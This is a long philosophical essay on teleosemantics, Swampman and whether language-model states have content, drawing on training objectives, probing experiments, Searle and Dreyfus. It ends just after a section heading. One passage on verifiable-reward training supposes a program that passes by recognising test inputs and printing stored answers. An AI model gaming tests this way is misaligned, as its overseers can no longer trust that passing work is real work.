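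Papineau used to say the same. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he explains that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, changed his mind by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Replying that they might be conscious wouldn't help, because most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing people is worse because they have plans and relationships, which require states with content. Papineau therefore distinguished the role that beliefs play in guiding action from the states that fill this role. He argued that states with a history of selection fill it in the actual world, but that other states might fill it in an imaginary world, and we would care about those instead. So Swampman could have beliefs without undermining a theory about the actual world.

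This defence depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau allows that a theory can survive a few real exceptions, as chemistry survives rare molecules of heavy water, but he says that plenty of actual Swamppeople would refute his theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to revive the objection using only real organisms. Language models are also real, so if they have states that play the role of beliefs, and no selection produced those states, Papineau can't dismiss them as he dismisses Swampman. He would have to show that the states don't play that role or that training is a kind of selection.

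The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that history doesn't explain thought in the way that H₂O explains water. Water's molecular structure explains why it boils and flows as it does, but the present structure of the brain, which Swampman shares, explains how a belief affects behaviour. Papineau replies that the nature of a kind is instead supposed to explain why the same features keep occurring together. Sight, hearing and echolocation evolved separately in many animals, yet they have a lot in common because of similar selective pressures. For example, they recognise the same thing from varied stimuli, build up their results in stages and improve through conditioning.

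This is a good answer to Schulte, but it doesn't obviously favour evolution over training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes image classifiers whose early layers detect edges and whose later layers respond to parts of objects, much like the stages Papineau finds in animal vision. If pressure to get things right explains the resemblance among animals, it may also explain the resemblance between animals and classifiers.

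### Letting content come later

Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports his view that content can arise once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Suppose Swampman reaches for a branch, misses, and adjusts his next attempt. If a brain state persists because it brought his hand to the branch, it has a short history of selection. Shea also counts a state's past contributions to keeping a system alive, so even a state unchanged by learning could gain content by steering Swampman away from deep water.

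On this view, Swampman might greet a friend on Monday without having any thoughts, but have thoughts by Friday when he gives the same greeting. That is odd, but it seems easier to accept than a lifetime without thoughts. Millikan can't easily adopt this view, because she holds that how a creature's personal past fixes what its thoughts are about depends on its evolutionary past, which Swampman can never acquire.

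### Functions without a past

Other philosophers still tie content to function but define function without reference to history. Bence Nanay says that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Even a diseased heart therefore has the function of pumping, since pumping would help. He applies this to the states that guide action most directly, such as the one that represents where a cup is when someone reaches for it. Swampman's states would have such functions immediately. Timothy Schroeder instead explains function in terms of regulation, the kind of feedback that keeps body temperature steady. For him, a state represents prey if the system that produces the state is set up to correct it when it fails to match the presence of prey.

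Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that both theories rely on what a system would do, which depends on its circumstances. If the theories use the animal's actual circumstances, content disappears too easily. A zoo animal whose keepers control its breeding may be unable to improve its fitness by anything it does, so on Nanay's theory the states that guide its actions would represent nothing. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfold would deprive visual states of content because the visual system could no longer correct them, yet people can have visual images in the dark.

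The theories could instead appeal to standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. But the standard conditions for a visual system include healthy eyes properly connected to a healthy brain. Hundertmark argues that these conditions are standard because the system was designed to work that way, and that design in living things depends on past selection. If so, the theories would again depend on history and imply that Swampman has no thoughts.

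The first half of the dilemma is convincing, but the second is less so because it assumes that only history can set the standard. Gualtiero Piccinini, for example, bases functions on the regular contributions that traits of a type make to goals such as survival. Hundertmark agrees that a theory about types, rather than individual traits, is the most promising way out of the dilemma, but he doubts that it could give Swampman thoughts. Swampman is the only one of his type unless he counts as the same type as human beings, who are usually grouped by ancestry.

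### Three identical files

In an invented example, engineers train a small network to tell from echoes whether a cattle trough contains water, and its output opens a valve when the trough is dry. The trained network is a file of 1,000 weights, each stored as 16 bits. An engineer copies the file to a second farm. On a third farm, a faulty device writes random bits to a disk and happens to produce an identical file. The chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶, so the third file is about as fanciful as Swampman.

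A file on a disk doesn't detect anything, so the question is whether the network's states are about water when it runs. Given the same echoes, the three networks go through the same states and open the valve at the same moments. Suppose that training can give a network functions, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues on the ground that training is a form of artificial selection. The replies to Swampman then give these answers:

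| Reply | Trained file | Copy | Chance file |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, no content | content | content, if copied because the original worked | no content |
| Scientific identification | content | content, on the same condition | no content, or irrelevant because imaginary |
| Content through learning | content | content | none at first |
| Function without history | same answer as the others | same answer as the others | same answer as the others |

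The last row isn't marked "content" throughout because Nanay defines functions by an organism's fitness, and a network isn't an organism. Strictly applied, his theory gives none of the three any content. If helping the network succeed at its task were enough for a function, all three would have content.

Unlike Swampman, the copied network resembles its original because it was copied from it. A different bit in the original file would have meant a different bit in the copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson, and that their resemblance is pure coincidence. Millikan's examples of copying include nonliving things. Papineau illustrates Millikan's notion of a historical kind with copies of *Moby Dick*, which are alike because they all go back to one original.

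But copying alone doesn't pass on a proper function, since the new item must also exist because earlier items performed that function. The copy on the second farm meets this condition if the engineer made it because the first network detected water well. An automatic backup of the whole disk probably doesn't, since the backup program would have copied a useless file just as accurately. A defender of the theory could answer that backups exist to preserve working files and so pass their functions on. Without such an answer, two copies of one network could differ in content because of why they were made, which is hard to believe.

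The chance file could gain content later. If the farmer tests it and keeps it because the valve opens at the right times, it begins to have a history of selection. Some philosophers count selectively keeping existing things as selection, even when nothing reproduces.

The closest published parallel concerns brain implants. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson imagine a silicon implant that restores a patient's lost beliefs, and a replica, formed by chance, that surgeons use by mistake. They say it would be absurd for the patient to complain about the replica's history. Papineau agrees that the patient would care only about what the implant does, but he says this does not refute teleosemantics, because the replica is imaginary.

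### Does the chain have to end in evolution?

Anyone who thinks Swampman has thoughts from the start, or acquires them simply by learning, can't use missing evolutionary history as the reason machines lack them, because Swampman has no evolutionary history either. They can still deny that machines think, but they need a different reason, such as that Swampman has a living body, human senses and a human brain, and a language model has none of these.

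Someone who appeals to history to deny that Swampman has thoughts must say which kind of history matters, because a trained network, unlike Swampman, has some kinds. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that teleosemantics needn't require natural selection. On his view, something means what it has been optimised to reflect. A training algorithm optimised the language model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised people. This chain ends in natural selection, but Demski sees no need to include that in the definition of meaning.

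He also considers dropping the requirement of a past optimiser and requiring only the structure that optimisation produces. Swampman would then have thoughts immediately. But if drifting gas somewhere in the universe happened to form the pattern "1+1=2", that would mean something too. Requiring a real history excludes the gas, and Swampman's thoughts would still soon acquire meaning as his brain adjusted them to his surroundings. Demski regards either option as reasonable and describes his discussion as too loose for firm conclusions. One reader replied that the gas can be excluded without excluding Swampman, because the gas has no system that produces the pattern for another system to use, whereas Swampman has a complete set of such systems.

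Millikan could object that nothing settles what a learning process is supposed to achieve unless something earlier has a function. That is a reason to think learning depends on earlier functions, but not yet a reason to think only natural selection could supply them. It also doesn't help her to point out that every language model has evolution in its causal history. Evolution led to the models through the engineers who built them, and if a model's functions only pass on what the engineers intended, its content is derived.

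## Whether training gives a network functions and content of its own

Engineers choose a language model's training data and write the formula that measures its errors, but they don't design the states inside it. No engineer picks a pattern of activity to stand for Poland, for example. If training produces such a pattern, it does so because the pattern lowered the error, and researchers may find it years later or never. If the pattern has a function, that function can't come from an engineer's intention, because no engineer intended anything for the pattern. It would have to come from training, which would then have to be the kind of process that can give states functions. Those who credit the model with content about Poland also need the function to concern Poland itself, not merely the word "Poland".

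### Functions that come from learning

Fred Dretske gave learning the central role in representation in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Many internal states indicate a condition, meaning that they regularly occur when it holds. For Dretske, an indicator becomes a representation when learning gives it control of a movement because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only while a tone is sounding. Some state of its brain already occurs whenever the tone sounds. The rewarded presses strengthen the link between that state and the pressing movement because the state occurs with the tone. The state now has the function of indicating the tone, so it misrepresents if a passing lorry sets it off when no tone is sounding. If the link had formed by accident, the state would cause the same press but would not have that function.

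Justin Garson, in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019), applies selection to the parts of a single brain. Connections between neurons compete, and some last at the expense of others because of what they do. On his theory, a thing's function is the activity that led to its being copied or kept in preference to other members of its population. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but resisting the waves isn't their function, because one rock's survival doesn't affect another's and so the rocks don't form a population in his sense.

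Nicholas Shea's theory has no such requirement. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that Shea asks which processes stabilised a system's dispositions. Evolution can do this, and so can learning from feedback or behaviour that helps an individual last longer. An outcome counts as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped create or strengthen the disposition that produced it.

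### What each training step keeps

The loss in pre-training is the prediction error, −log p, averaged over a stretch of T tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters, xₜ is the token at position t, and the upright bar means "given". The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. In its simplest form, the update is

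θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and each city's name is a single token. After "is", the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.7, "Kraków" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token. The gradient for each score is the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for "Warsaw" and 0 for every other token. For "Warsaw" that is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and for "Kraków" it is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Subtracting the gradient therefore raises the score of "Warsaw" and lowers that of "Kraków". An algorithm then carries the calculation back through the network and adjusts the parameters that contributed to each score.

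This step strengthens whatever made "Warsaw" likelier after those words, because "Warsaw" came next in the text. The formula contains nothing about Poland, so if the writer had mistakenly written "Kraków", the same step would have strengthened whatever made "Kraków" likelier.

Fine-tuning on people's ratings uses a different objective. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which they will prefer. Engineers then adjust the language model to increase

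J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p₀)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the second network's score for that answer, and E takes the average. The KL term measures how far the model's answers (p) have drifted from those it gave before this stage (p₀), and β sets the penalty for drifting. This objective keeps whatever led to answers that people preferred. If engineers replace the ratings with tests, so that r is 1 when a program passes and 0 when it fails, the objective keeps whatever led to programs that pass.

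### Selection without rivals

Training changes a single network rather than selecting among a population of rivals. This hardly matters for Dretske's and Shea's theories, because a rat learning to press a bar is also a single system that changes in response to results. Garson's theory is harder for a trained network to satisfy.

Something in training does compete. Probabilities add up to 1, so "Warsaw" can only gain at the expense of other tokens. In fine-tuning, the resemblance to evolution is remarkably close. The answers that would maximise J follow a simple rule:

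new share of y = old share of y × exp(r/β) ÷ the average of exp(r/β)

In a simple model of evolution, a type's share of the next generation is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. When reinforcement learning penalizes a network for departing from its original behavior, the same formula gives the optimal share of each answer, with exp(r/β) in place of fitness, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer starts with a share of 0.6 and a wrong one with 0.4, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is about 7.4 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one, so the correct answer's share rises to about 0.92. Actual training only approximates this result.

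But these competitors are answers, and teleosemantics requires functions for the states that produce them. Some of those states may have survived without doing anything. If a parameter makes no difference to the error, its gradient is zero and the basic update doesn't change it, much as a neutral mutation can persist in a population. Surviving training therefore isn't enough to give a state a function, because the state must also have taken its present form because that form reduced the error.

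A gradient is calculated from an actual prediction and the contribution that the existing parameters made to it. One might also object that the gradient describes small changes that nobody has tried, while evolution works on effects that actually occurred. Even so, the process seems close enough to learning from feedback to satisfy Shea, though probably not Garson. Cojocariu accepts that gradient descent is genuine selection but objects to what it selects for, and denies that language models are connected to the world in the right way.

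Accepting this may mean attributing content to more systems than defenders want. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A boiler's controller might then have states about temperature. A theory that already attributes representations to bacteria can accept that result, but then passing the test does little to distinguish a network from much simpler systems.

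### Two conditions for being about the world

Bender and Koller illustrated their doubts about language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Its replies may seem sensible, but the octopus appears to have no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

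In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (February 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can achieve referential grounding without a body and with text as its only input. For a state to be grounded, they say, it must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to a thing in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

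Coelho Mollo and Millière think the causal condition is the easier one to meet. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so even word order carries information. In "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, the verbs come in the order of the events. The model is connected to those events entirely through other people, as a student is to quarks. They describe a model as one more link in a chain of testimony.

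Williams sees an obstacle here, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, imaginary or merely possible. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is near the speaker. This is a good objection to treating the model's states as coconut detectors. The objection is weaker if the states carry general information, such as that coconuts grow on palms, because a writer can convey that without being near a coconut.

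The historical condition is harder to meet because the training objective seems to concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens. To show how training could create an ultimate function, they imagine judges who rank pairs of answers solely by how much truth each contains. Training then makes the higher-ranked answers more likely. States persist because they carried information that made answers true, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

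Such a model may still make things up. A state can have the function of tracking the facts even if it often fails, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg though most never do. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that helpfulness, another common standard in fine-tuning, also depends on the world, since advice helps only if it works.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a model has content. Pre-training produces most of what is impressive about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple organisms can have states with content and a complicated system can produce impressive results without any. This reply is fair, but it has a strange consequence, which they accept. If pre-training alone happened to produce exactly the same parameters as a fine-tuned model has, the two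 models would give identical answers, but any states that got their content from fine-tuning in one model would lack that content in the other.

They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways. A model could memorise thousands of sentences about a flood, or it could predict them all from one state that tracks whether the river has burst its banks. The second method needs fewer parameters, so training should tend to favour it. The same reasoning applies within a single prompt. A model shown a few colour words with their numerical codes can supply the code for another colour word, and its answer is correct only if the code matches the actual colour.

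### A board behind the moves

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely most on an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move in a game from lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then examined the network's internal activity with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read a given fact from such activity, and found that it encoded the position on the board.

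A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found that certain directions in the network's activity encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. When they altered the activity to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. A later part of the network was therefore using the encoded position, which is roughly what Millikan requires of a consumer.

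Even so, the result doesn't settle what the states are about. A full list of moves determines the position, so a state that matches the board also matches a fact about the list. As with the frogs at Fodor's pond, a history of success fits both descriptions. A defender can reply that the board explains the success better, since the legal moves depend on where the discs are and the list matters only because it reveals this. That reply works if people played the games on real boards. But a program can generate games without any board or discs, and then the states would be about an abstract position at most.

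Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that games are a special case, since they have fixed rules and a fixed set of pieces, while most text is much messier. They expect pre-training to produce content about the world only in limited areas.

### Likely words and actual capitals

Ordinary language models are a better test, and Williams discusses several experiments on them. In one from 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied how models answer questions about capitals. At certain layers, a model added a list of numbers to its internal activity, and its answer changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, it tended to answer "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so the full mechanism must be more complicated, but the relation between country and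 capital seems to help produce the answers.

But two relations are involved here: Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and the word "Warsaw" often appears near "capital" and "Poland". To separate them, Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the most likely word.

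Williams uses the model's training history to decide which task it has. Pre-training strengthens likely continuations whether they are true or false, so he takes a purely pre-trained model's task to be predicting text. Fine-tuning on ratings penalizes false answers because they are false, so it can give a model the task of getting the facts right. On this account, a pre-trained model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds at its task, while a fine-tuned model that gives the same answer fails.

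Even a model whose only task is to predict text might represent actual capitals as a step towards its predictions. Williams gives the example of a text by someone who is bad at geography, which a model could continue by starting from the real capitals and then departing from them. Researchers could test whether models work like this by altering a model's internal activity so that it corresponds more closely either to the real capitals or to the statistics of the words, and seeing which change improves its predictions more. The test needs cases where a country's capital is not the city that occurs most often with its name. There are probably many of these. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

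Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with two purely pre-trained models. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activity, and then pushed the activity away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming a city's country. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only a little. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true rather than by how probable they were, which is the proper standard for these models, and because they didn't test the rival explanation that the models rely on which words occur together. The experiment makes it hard to dismiss the encoded geography as a useless by-product, but leaves open whether the models' states are about places or about words for places.

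### Facts or raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws a more sceptical conclusion from teleosemantics. It holds that the states of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. On this view, neither stage gives a model states about the world. The paper leaves open whether the models understand anything, because it denies that understanding has to be directed at the world.

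A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the answer "Sydney", and training will strengthen whatever produced it, just as it would have strengthened the source of a true answer. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet gets no meal, whatever anyone believes about the pellet, so in the frog's history snapping brought a benefit only when it caught real food. In the model's history, the raters' beliefs explain all the ratings, while the facts explain only those where the beliefs are correct. This is a serious problem for the argument from fine-tuning, even if the judges care only about truth, because they can still be mistaken.

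*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its data and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

However, "representing human beliefs" can mean two things. A state could represent that people believe Canberra is the capital of Australia, which is a fact about people, or it could have the same content as their belief, which is about Canberra. A schoolgirl who learns the capital from her teacher, and gets a mark for repeating it, forms a belief about the city, not about her teacher. If the teacher says "Sydney", she forms a false belief about Australia. Critics need to explain why training on ratings should instead produce states about what people believe. They could say that the girl, unlike the model, has evolved ways of learning and can check the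 answer on a map. But then their argument depends on those other abilities, and approval from others doesn't by itself make her thoughts about those people.

Cojocariu argues that a language model depends on its raters' connection to the world and has none of its own. When a frog's detector fails, the frog itself goes hungry. When a model's answer fails, a rater compares the text with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. In his view, teleosemantics always assumed that the system with the representations was also the one coping with the world, and no one needed to say so until language models appeared.

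Dog breeding is a problem for part of this argument. Breeders kept the pointers that pointed at game birds, so the standard of success came from people who wanted to shoot birds. It would be strange to conclude that a pointer's state is about the breeder's approval or about nothing, so a standard set by someone else doesn't rule out content. Cojocariu can answer that a pointer smells and sees birds, whereas a model receives only text. On that answer, a model would lack content mainly because it lacks direct contact with the world, and the origin of the standard would matter less.

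Cojocariu's main example is a language model that settlers take from Earth to Mars, where gravity is 0.38 of Earth's and going outside without a suit is fatal. The settlers gradually change how they use words such as "heavy" and "outside" to fit their new life. The model will keep suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing. Cojocariu infers that the model's states follow text about a world rather than the world itself.

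The example shows that the model has no up-to-date contact with Mars, but a theory based on history doesn't require it. A frog in a laboratory keeps snapping at pellets, and Millikan still holds that its signal represents food. A man who has been out of touch with his home town for thirty years has outdated beliefs about it, and they are outdated because they are about that town. The advice about fresh air could likewise come from states that are about air and fit Earth but not Mars. Cojocariu would say that the frog and the man were once in contact with what their states are about, so his case again depends on contact.

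### When the computer decides

Much recent fine-tuning rewards a model for results that a computer can check, such as a program that runs correctly. If the task is to write a program that sorts numbers, the computer can run the model's program on the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. Suppose programmers widely believe that a certain command sorts a list, but it actually reverses the list. Raters who only read the code would reward a program that used the command, but the program would fail the test.

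This avoids the problem of the mistaken rater, because no one's opinion of the answer affects the reward. It also weakens the claim that training selects only for suitable language. The model still produces text, but which of its internal states persist depends on what the computer does when it runs that text. If a state persisted because it tracked what a command does, Shea's account gives good reason to say the state is about what the command does. The fact that people choose the tasks and write the tests doesn't rule this out, since breeders also decided what pointer dogs were for.

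It is still unclear which success determines a state's function. A program might pass by recognising the test lists and printing stored answers instead of sorting them, and training would reward it just the same. The state that recognised the lists would then have the function of passing the test, and "passes the test" would describe the selected effect better than "sorts numbers". Varied, hidden tests make this shortcut less likely to work, so training would usually favour states that track what programs do. But no set of tests covers every case, so part of the function may remain indeterminate, as it does for the frog.

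The content that this kind of training supplies is also narrow, because it concerns only programs and numbers. A model could learn to write perfect software without having any states about coconuts. To extend the idea, suppose the islander asks the octopus how to build a coconut catapult, builds what it suggests and telegraphs back whether the coconut flew. If the octopus adjusts its advice to such reports, the behaviour of wood, rope and coconuts begins to shape its states. The octopus still has to rely on the islander to be honest and observant. Engineers can remove this reliance on a human reporter, for example by training a robot's model on whether its arm picked up the cup.

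Tests do not answer every objection Cojocariu makes. He also holds that a frog's success matters to its survival, while a model's success means producing suitable language. If content requires that something be at stake for the system, better tests won't give a model that stake.

### What the sentences mean

Whether a model's internal states have content is a separate question from whether the sentences it produces do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* limits its hypothesis to the activations, the patterns of activity inside the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière derive the meaning of the text from the internal states. If states about Canberra help cause a sentence about Canberra, the sentence inherits their content and means something whether or not anyone reads it. A reader could then misunderstand a model as one person misunderstands another, by taking its words to express something its states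 did not represent.

Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to words. For Millikan, a word can have a proper function much as a heart can. People kept using "water" because it helped them communicate about water, and each new use copies earlier ones. A language model produces the word because it occurred often in the training text, and it occurred there because it had been useful. On this approach, the model's "water" could belong to the same family of copies as a person's and have the same meaning.

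Ants that happen to trace the letters of "water" in sand aren't copying anything, so their pattern has no meaning of its own. But the octopus copies the islanders' signals, so its "coconut" could mean coconut even if the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is. Bender and Koller would object that the octopus has no intention to communicate, since they define meaning as a relation between an expression and such an intention. The disagreement is partly about whether a word needs a new intention behind each use or can get its meaning from the history of its use. New sentences don't pose a special difficulty for Grindrod's approach, since they can be built from familiar words and grammar, much as a bee's mapping rule covers a dance that no bee has danced before.

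This approach does not address the sceptics' main claim. Even if the states of a pre-trained model represent only which words occur together, its sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can still be a true English sentence about Canberra. Its truth would then be no evidence that the model has a thought about the city. That evidence would have to come from experiments on the states themselves, like the one Williams proposes, and from the history of how training shaped them.

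## The unstated background that understanding relies on

Even if researchers found a state inside a language model that was about cutting, and showed that training had given it that function, it would still be unclear what counted as getting it right, because people cut grass by mowing it and cut a cake by slicing it. Someone who was asked to cut a cake and mowed it would not have done what the speaker asked. Yet "cut" isn't ambiguous in the way that "bank" is, and neither "cut the grass" nor "cut the cake" specifies the tool or the motion. John Searle used this example to argue that explicit thought relies on unstated know-how, which he called the Background. He developed the idea in *Intentionality* (1983) and *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

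### Where the rules run out

A rule that cutting grass means mowing it would fail on a turf farm, where a manager who says "Cut half an acre of grass for this customer" wants it sliced into strips, rather like cake. A second rule could cover turf farms, but it would fail when the manager wants the lawn outside the office mowed. Similarly, someone who orders a steak in a restaurant never mentions that it shouldn't arrive encased in concrete, and no customer could list everything to exclude.

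Searle's general argument is a regress:

1. A sentence or thought doesn't apply itself. Someone has to apply it to the case at hand.
2. If a further rule guides them, they have to apply that rule too.
3. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules.
4. So at some point people simply apply a rule correctly, using capacities that are not themselves rules or representations.

Searle accepts that a thought also depends on many other thoughts. A plan to run for president, for example, makes sense only alongside beliefs about elections. He calls this web of beliefs and desires the Network, and says that tracing it far enough leads to the Background. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Network as a mainstream idea and the Background as less widely shared.

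Searle thinks a thought needs a Background to have any content, not just to be used well. Without one, he holds, nothing would count as making a thought true or obeying an order. If he is right, the states of a machine with no Background could be neither correct nor incorrect, and a machine with a very different Background might mean something else by "cut".

However, the regress argument proves less than Searle wanted. A computer's processor needs no further instructions on how to carry out an instruction to add two numbers, because its circuits do the addition directly. So even the most rule-bound machine contains something that applies rules without further rules. The argument also doesn't show that whatever ends the regress holds no information about grass or steaks. A critic can say that diners do believe their steak will come without concrete, but have never had reason to think about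 it.

Searle has a better case with physical skills than with ordering steak. A beginner on skis follows instructions such as "put your weight on the downhill ski". Searle argues convincingly that an expert skier no longer needs these instructions, rather than following them faster and unconsciously.

### Knowing what matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a related argument against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At that time most researchers were trying to give computers explicit facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who led the laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected a few million facts to be enough for common sense. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, recalls thinking that knowing which facts mattered in a given situation was harder than storing them. One version of this difficulty is the frame problem, in which a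 program has to work out which of its stored facts need updating when something in the world changes.

Minsky proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with a list of the facts that normally matter. But a program must first identify the situation as a birthday party. If it needs another frame to do that, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on, which is the same regress Searle described.

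In a classroom, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners, notices the chalk marks on the board, and opens a window when the room gets warm. She takes it for granted that writing "open windows" on the board will not open them. According to Dreyfus, she does all this without searching through facts. He argues that years in classrooms have changed how the room looks to her, so she feels drawn to the window when the air is stuffy. He calls this skilled coping, an idea he took from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Brey (2001) credits him with drawing specific conclusions about AI from a tradition that had mostly discussed technology in general terms.

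Dreyfus went further than Searle in holding that coping at its best involves no representations. So on his view, the body supplies something that underlies content and makes it possible.

Dreyfus was hard on engineers who tried to build machines in this spirit. Rodney Brooks made insect-like robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal model of the world. Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Dreyfus admired both projects, but pointed out that their designers had decided in advance what could ever be relevant, and that neither the robots nor Pengi learned to treat anything new as relevant.

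He preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits learn smells. Freeman found that every neuron in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes odours, took part in perceiving each smell, and that learning a new smell shifted the activity patterns for all the others. He contrasted this with computer memory, which stores each item at its own address and can add one without changing the others. On his account, the pattern for carrot reflected what carrots had meant to that rabbit, such as a meal when it was hungry.

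Dreyfus's hardest example was betting on a horse race. People usually consider the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A good handicapper who comes across such a fact recognises that it matters. Since almost anything can turn out to be relevant to anything else, no list of relevant facts made beforehand will be complete.

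### Why Dreyfus thought a body was necessary

What is significant to people depends on their needs, their size and how they move, so Dreyfus concluded that a better brain model would not be enough and that a machine would also need a model of "a body very much like ours", including its pleasures and pains. He thought no one had any chance of building such a model.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, argues that to learn humanlike generalisations from its own experience, a network would have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can get hurt. A learner's examples always fit more than one pattern. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can correctly continue with 8, if each number doubles, or with 7, if the steps grow by one. People agree on which pattern to follow because they share a sense of what is reasonable.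 Engineers can build their own preferences into a network, but it then has only the common sense they gave it for that one task.

John Haugeland made a similar complaint more bluntly in 1979, when writing about what it takes to understand ordinary stories: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." A reader follows a story about shame or a broken promise partly because shame and promises matter in the reader's own life. In Haugeland's view, something that doesn't care how its own life goes can't understand why the characters act as they do.

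### Three separate claims

Writers often run together three claims about the Background:

- understanding needs one;
- nobody can write it down as a set of rules;
- only an evolved body can supply it.

A trained network shows that the first two can be true while the third is false. No engineer writes a language model rules for "cut", and the model uses many of the same weights whether the word applies to grass, cake or prices. Learning one thing can alter its response to everything else, so it resembles Freeman's rabbits more than the computer memory he contrasted them with. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested early on that neural networks might prove Heidegger and Wittgenstein right that people behave intelligently without a theory of the world. A child who plays with liquids and solids for several years, they wrote, may simply learn how typical cases behave, without forming principles of physics.

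The computer running a network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding weights, and someone who read every one of them would learn nothing about how to cut turf. Searle's Chinese Room argument gives a separate reason for denying that programs understand, and it doesn't depend on whether the know-how takes the form of rules.

Searle insisted that the Background depends on the brain, but he did not tie it to a body in the way Dreyfus did. He wrote in *Intentionality* that a person's upbringing and surroundings matter to the Background only through their effects on the brain, so a brain in a vat could have one too. But as Ratcliffe points out in *Realism, Biologism and 'The Background'*, Searle's arguments that the Background exists don't establish that it must be biological.

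The third claim therefore needs its own premise, and the best available is the brothers' point about generalisation. But that point leaves out a possibility that hardly existed in 1988. A network that has no human needs isn't limited to a designer's short list of approved answers, because it can learn from an enormous record of what people have found worth mentioning. Racing columnists, for example, mention quarrels between jockeys and owners when the quarrels affect the result. Perhaps a model can learn a human sense of relevance from such a record without sharing the needs behind it. Dreyfus could reply that this sense is borrowed and will fail in situations the record doesn't cover, a prediction that makes the dispute partly testable.

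### The councilmen and the demonstrators

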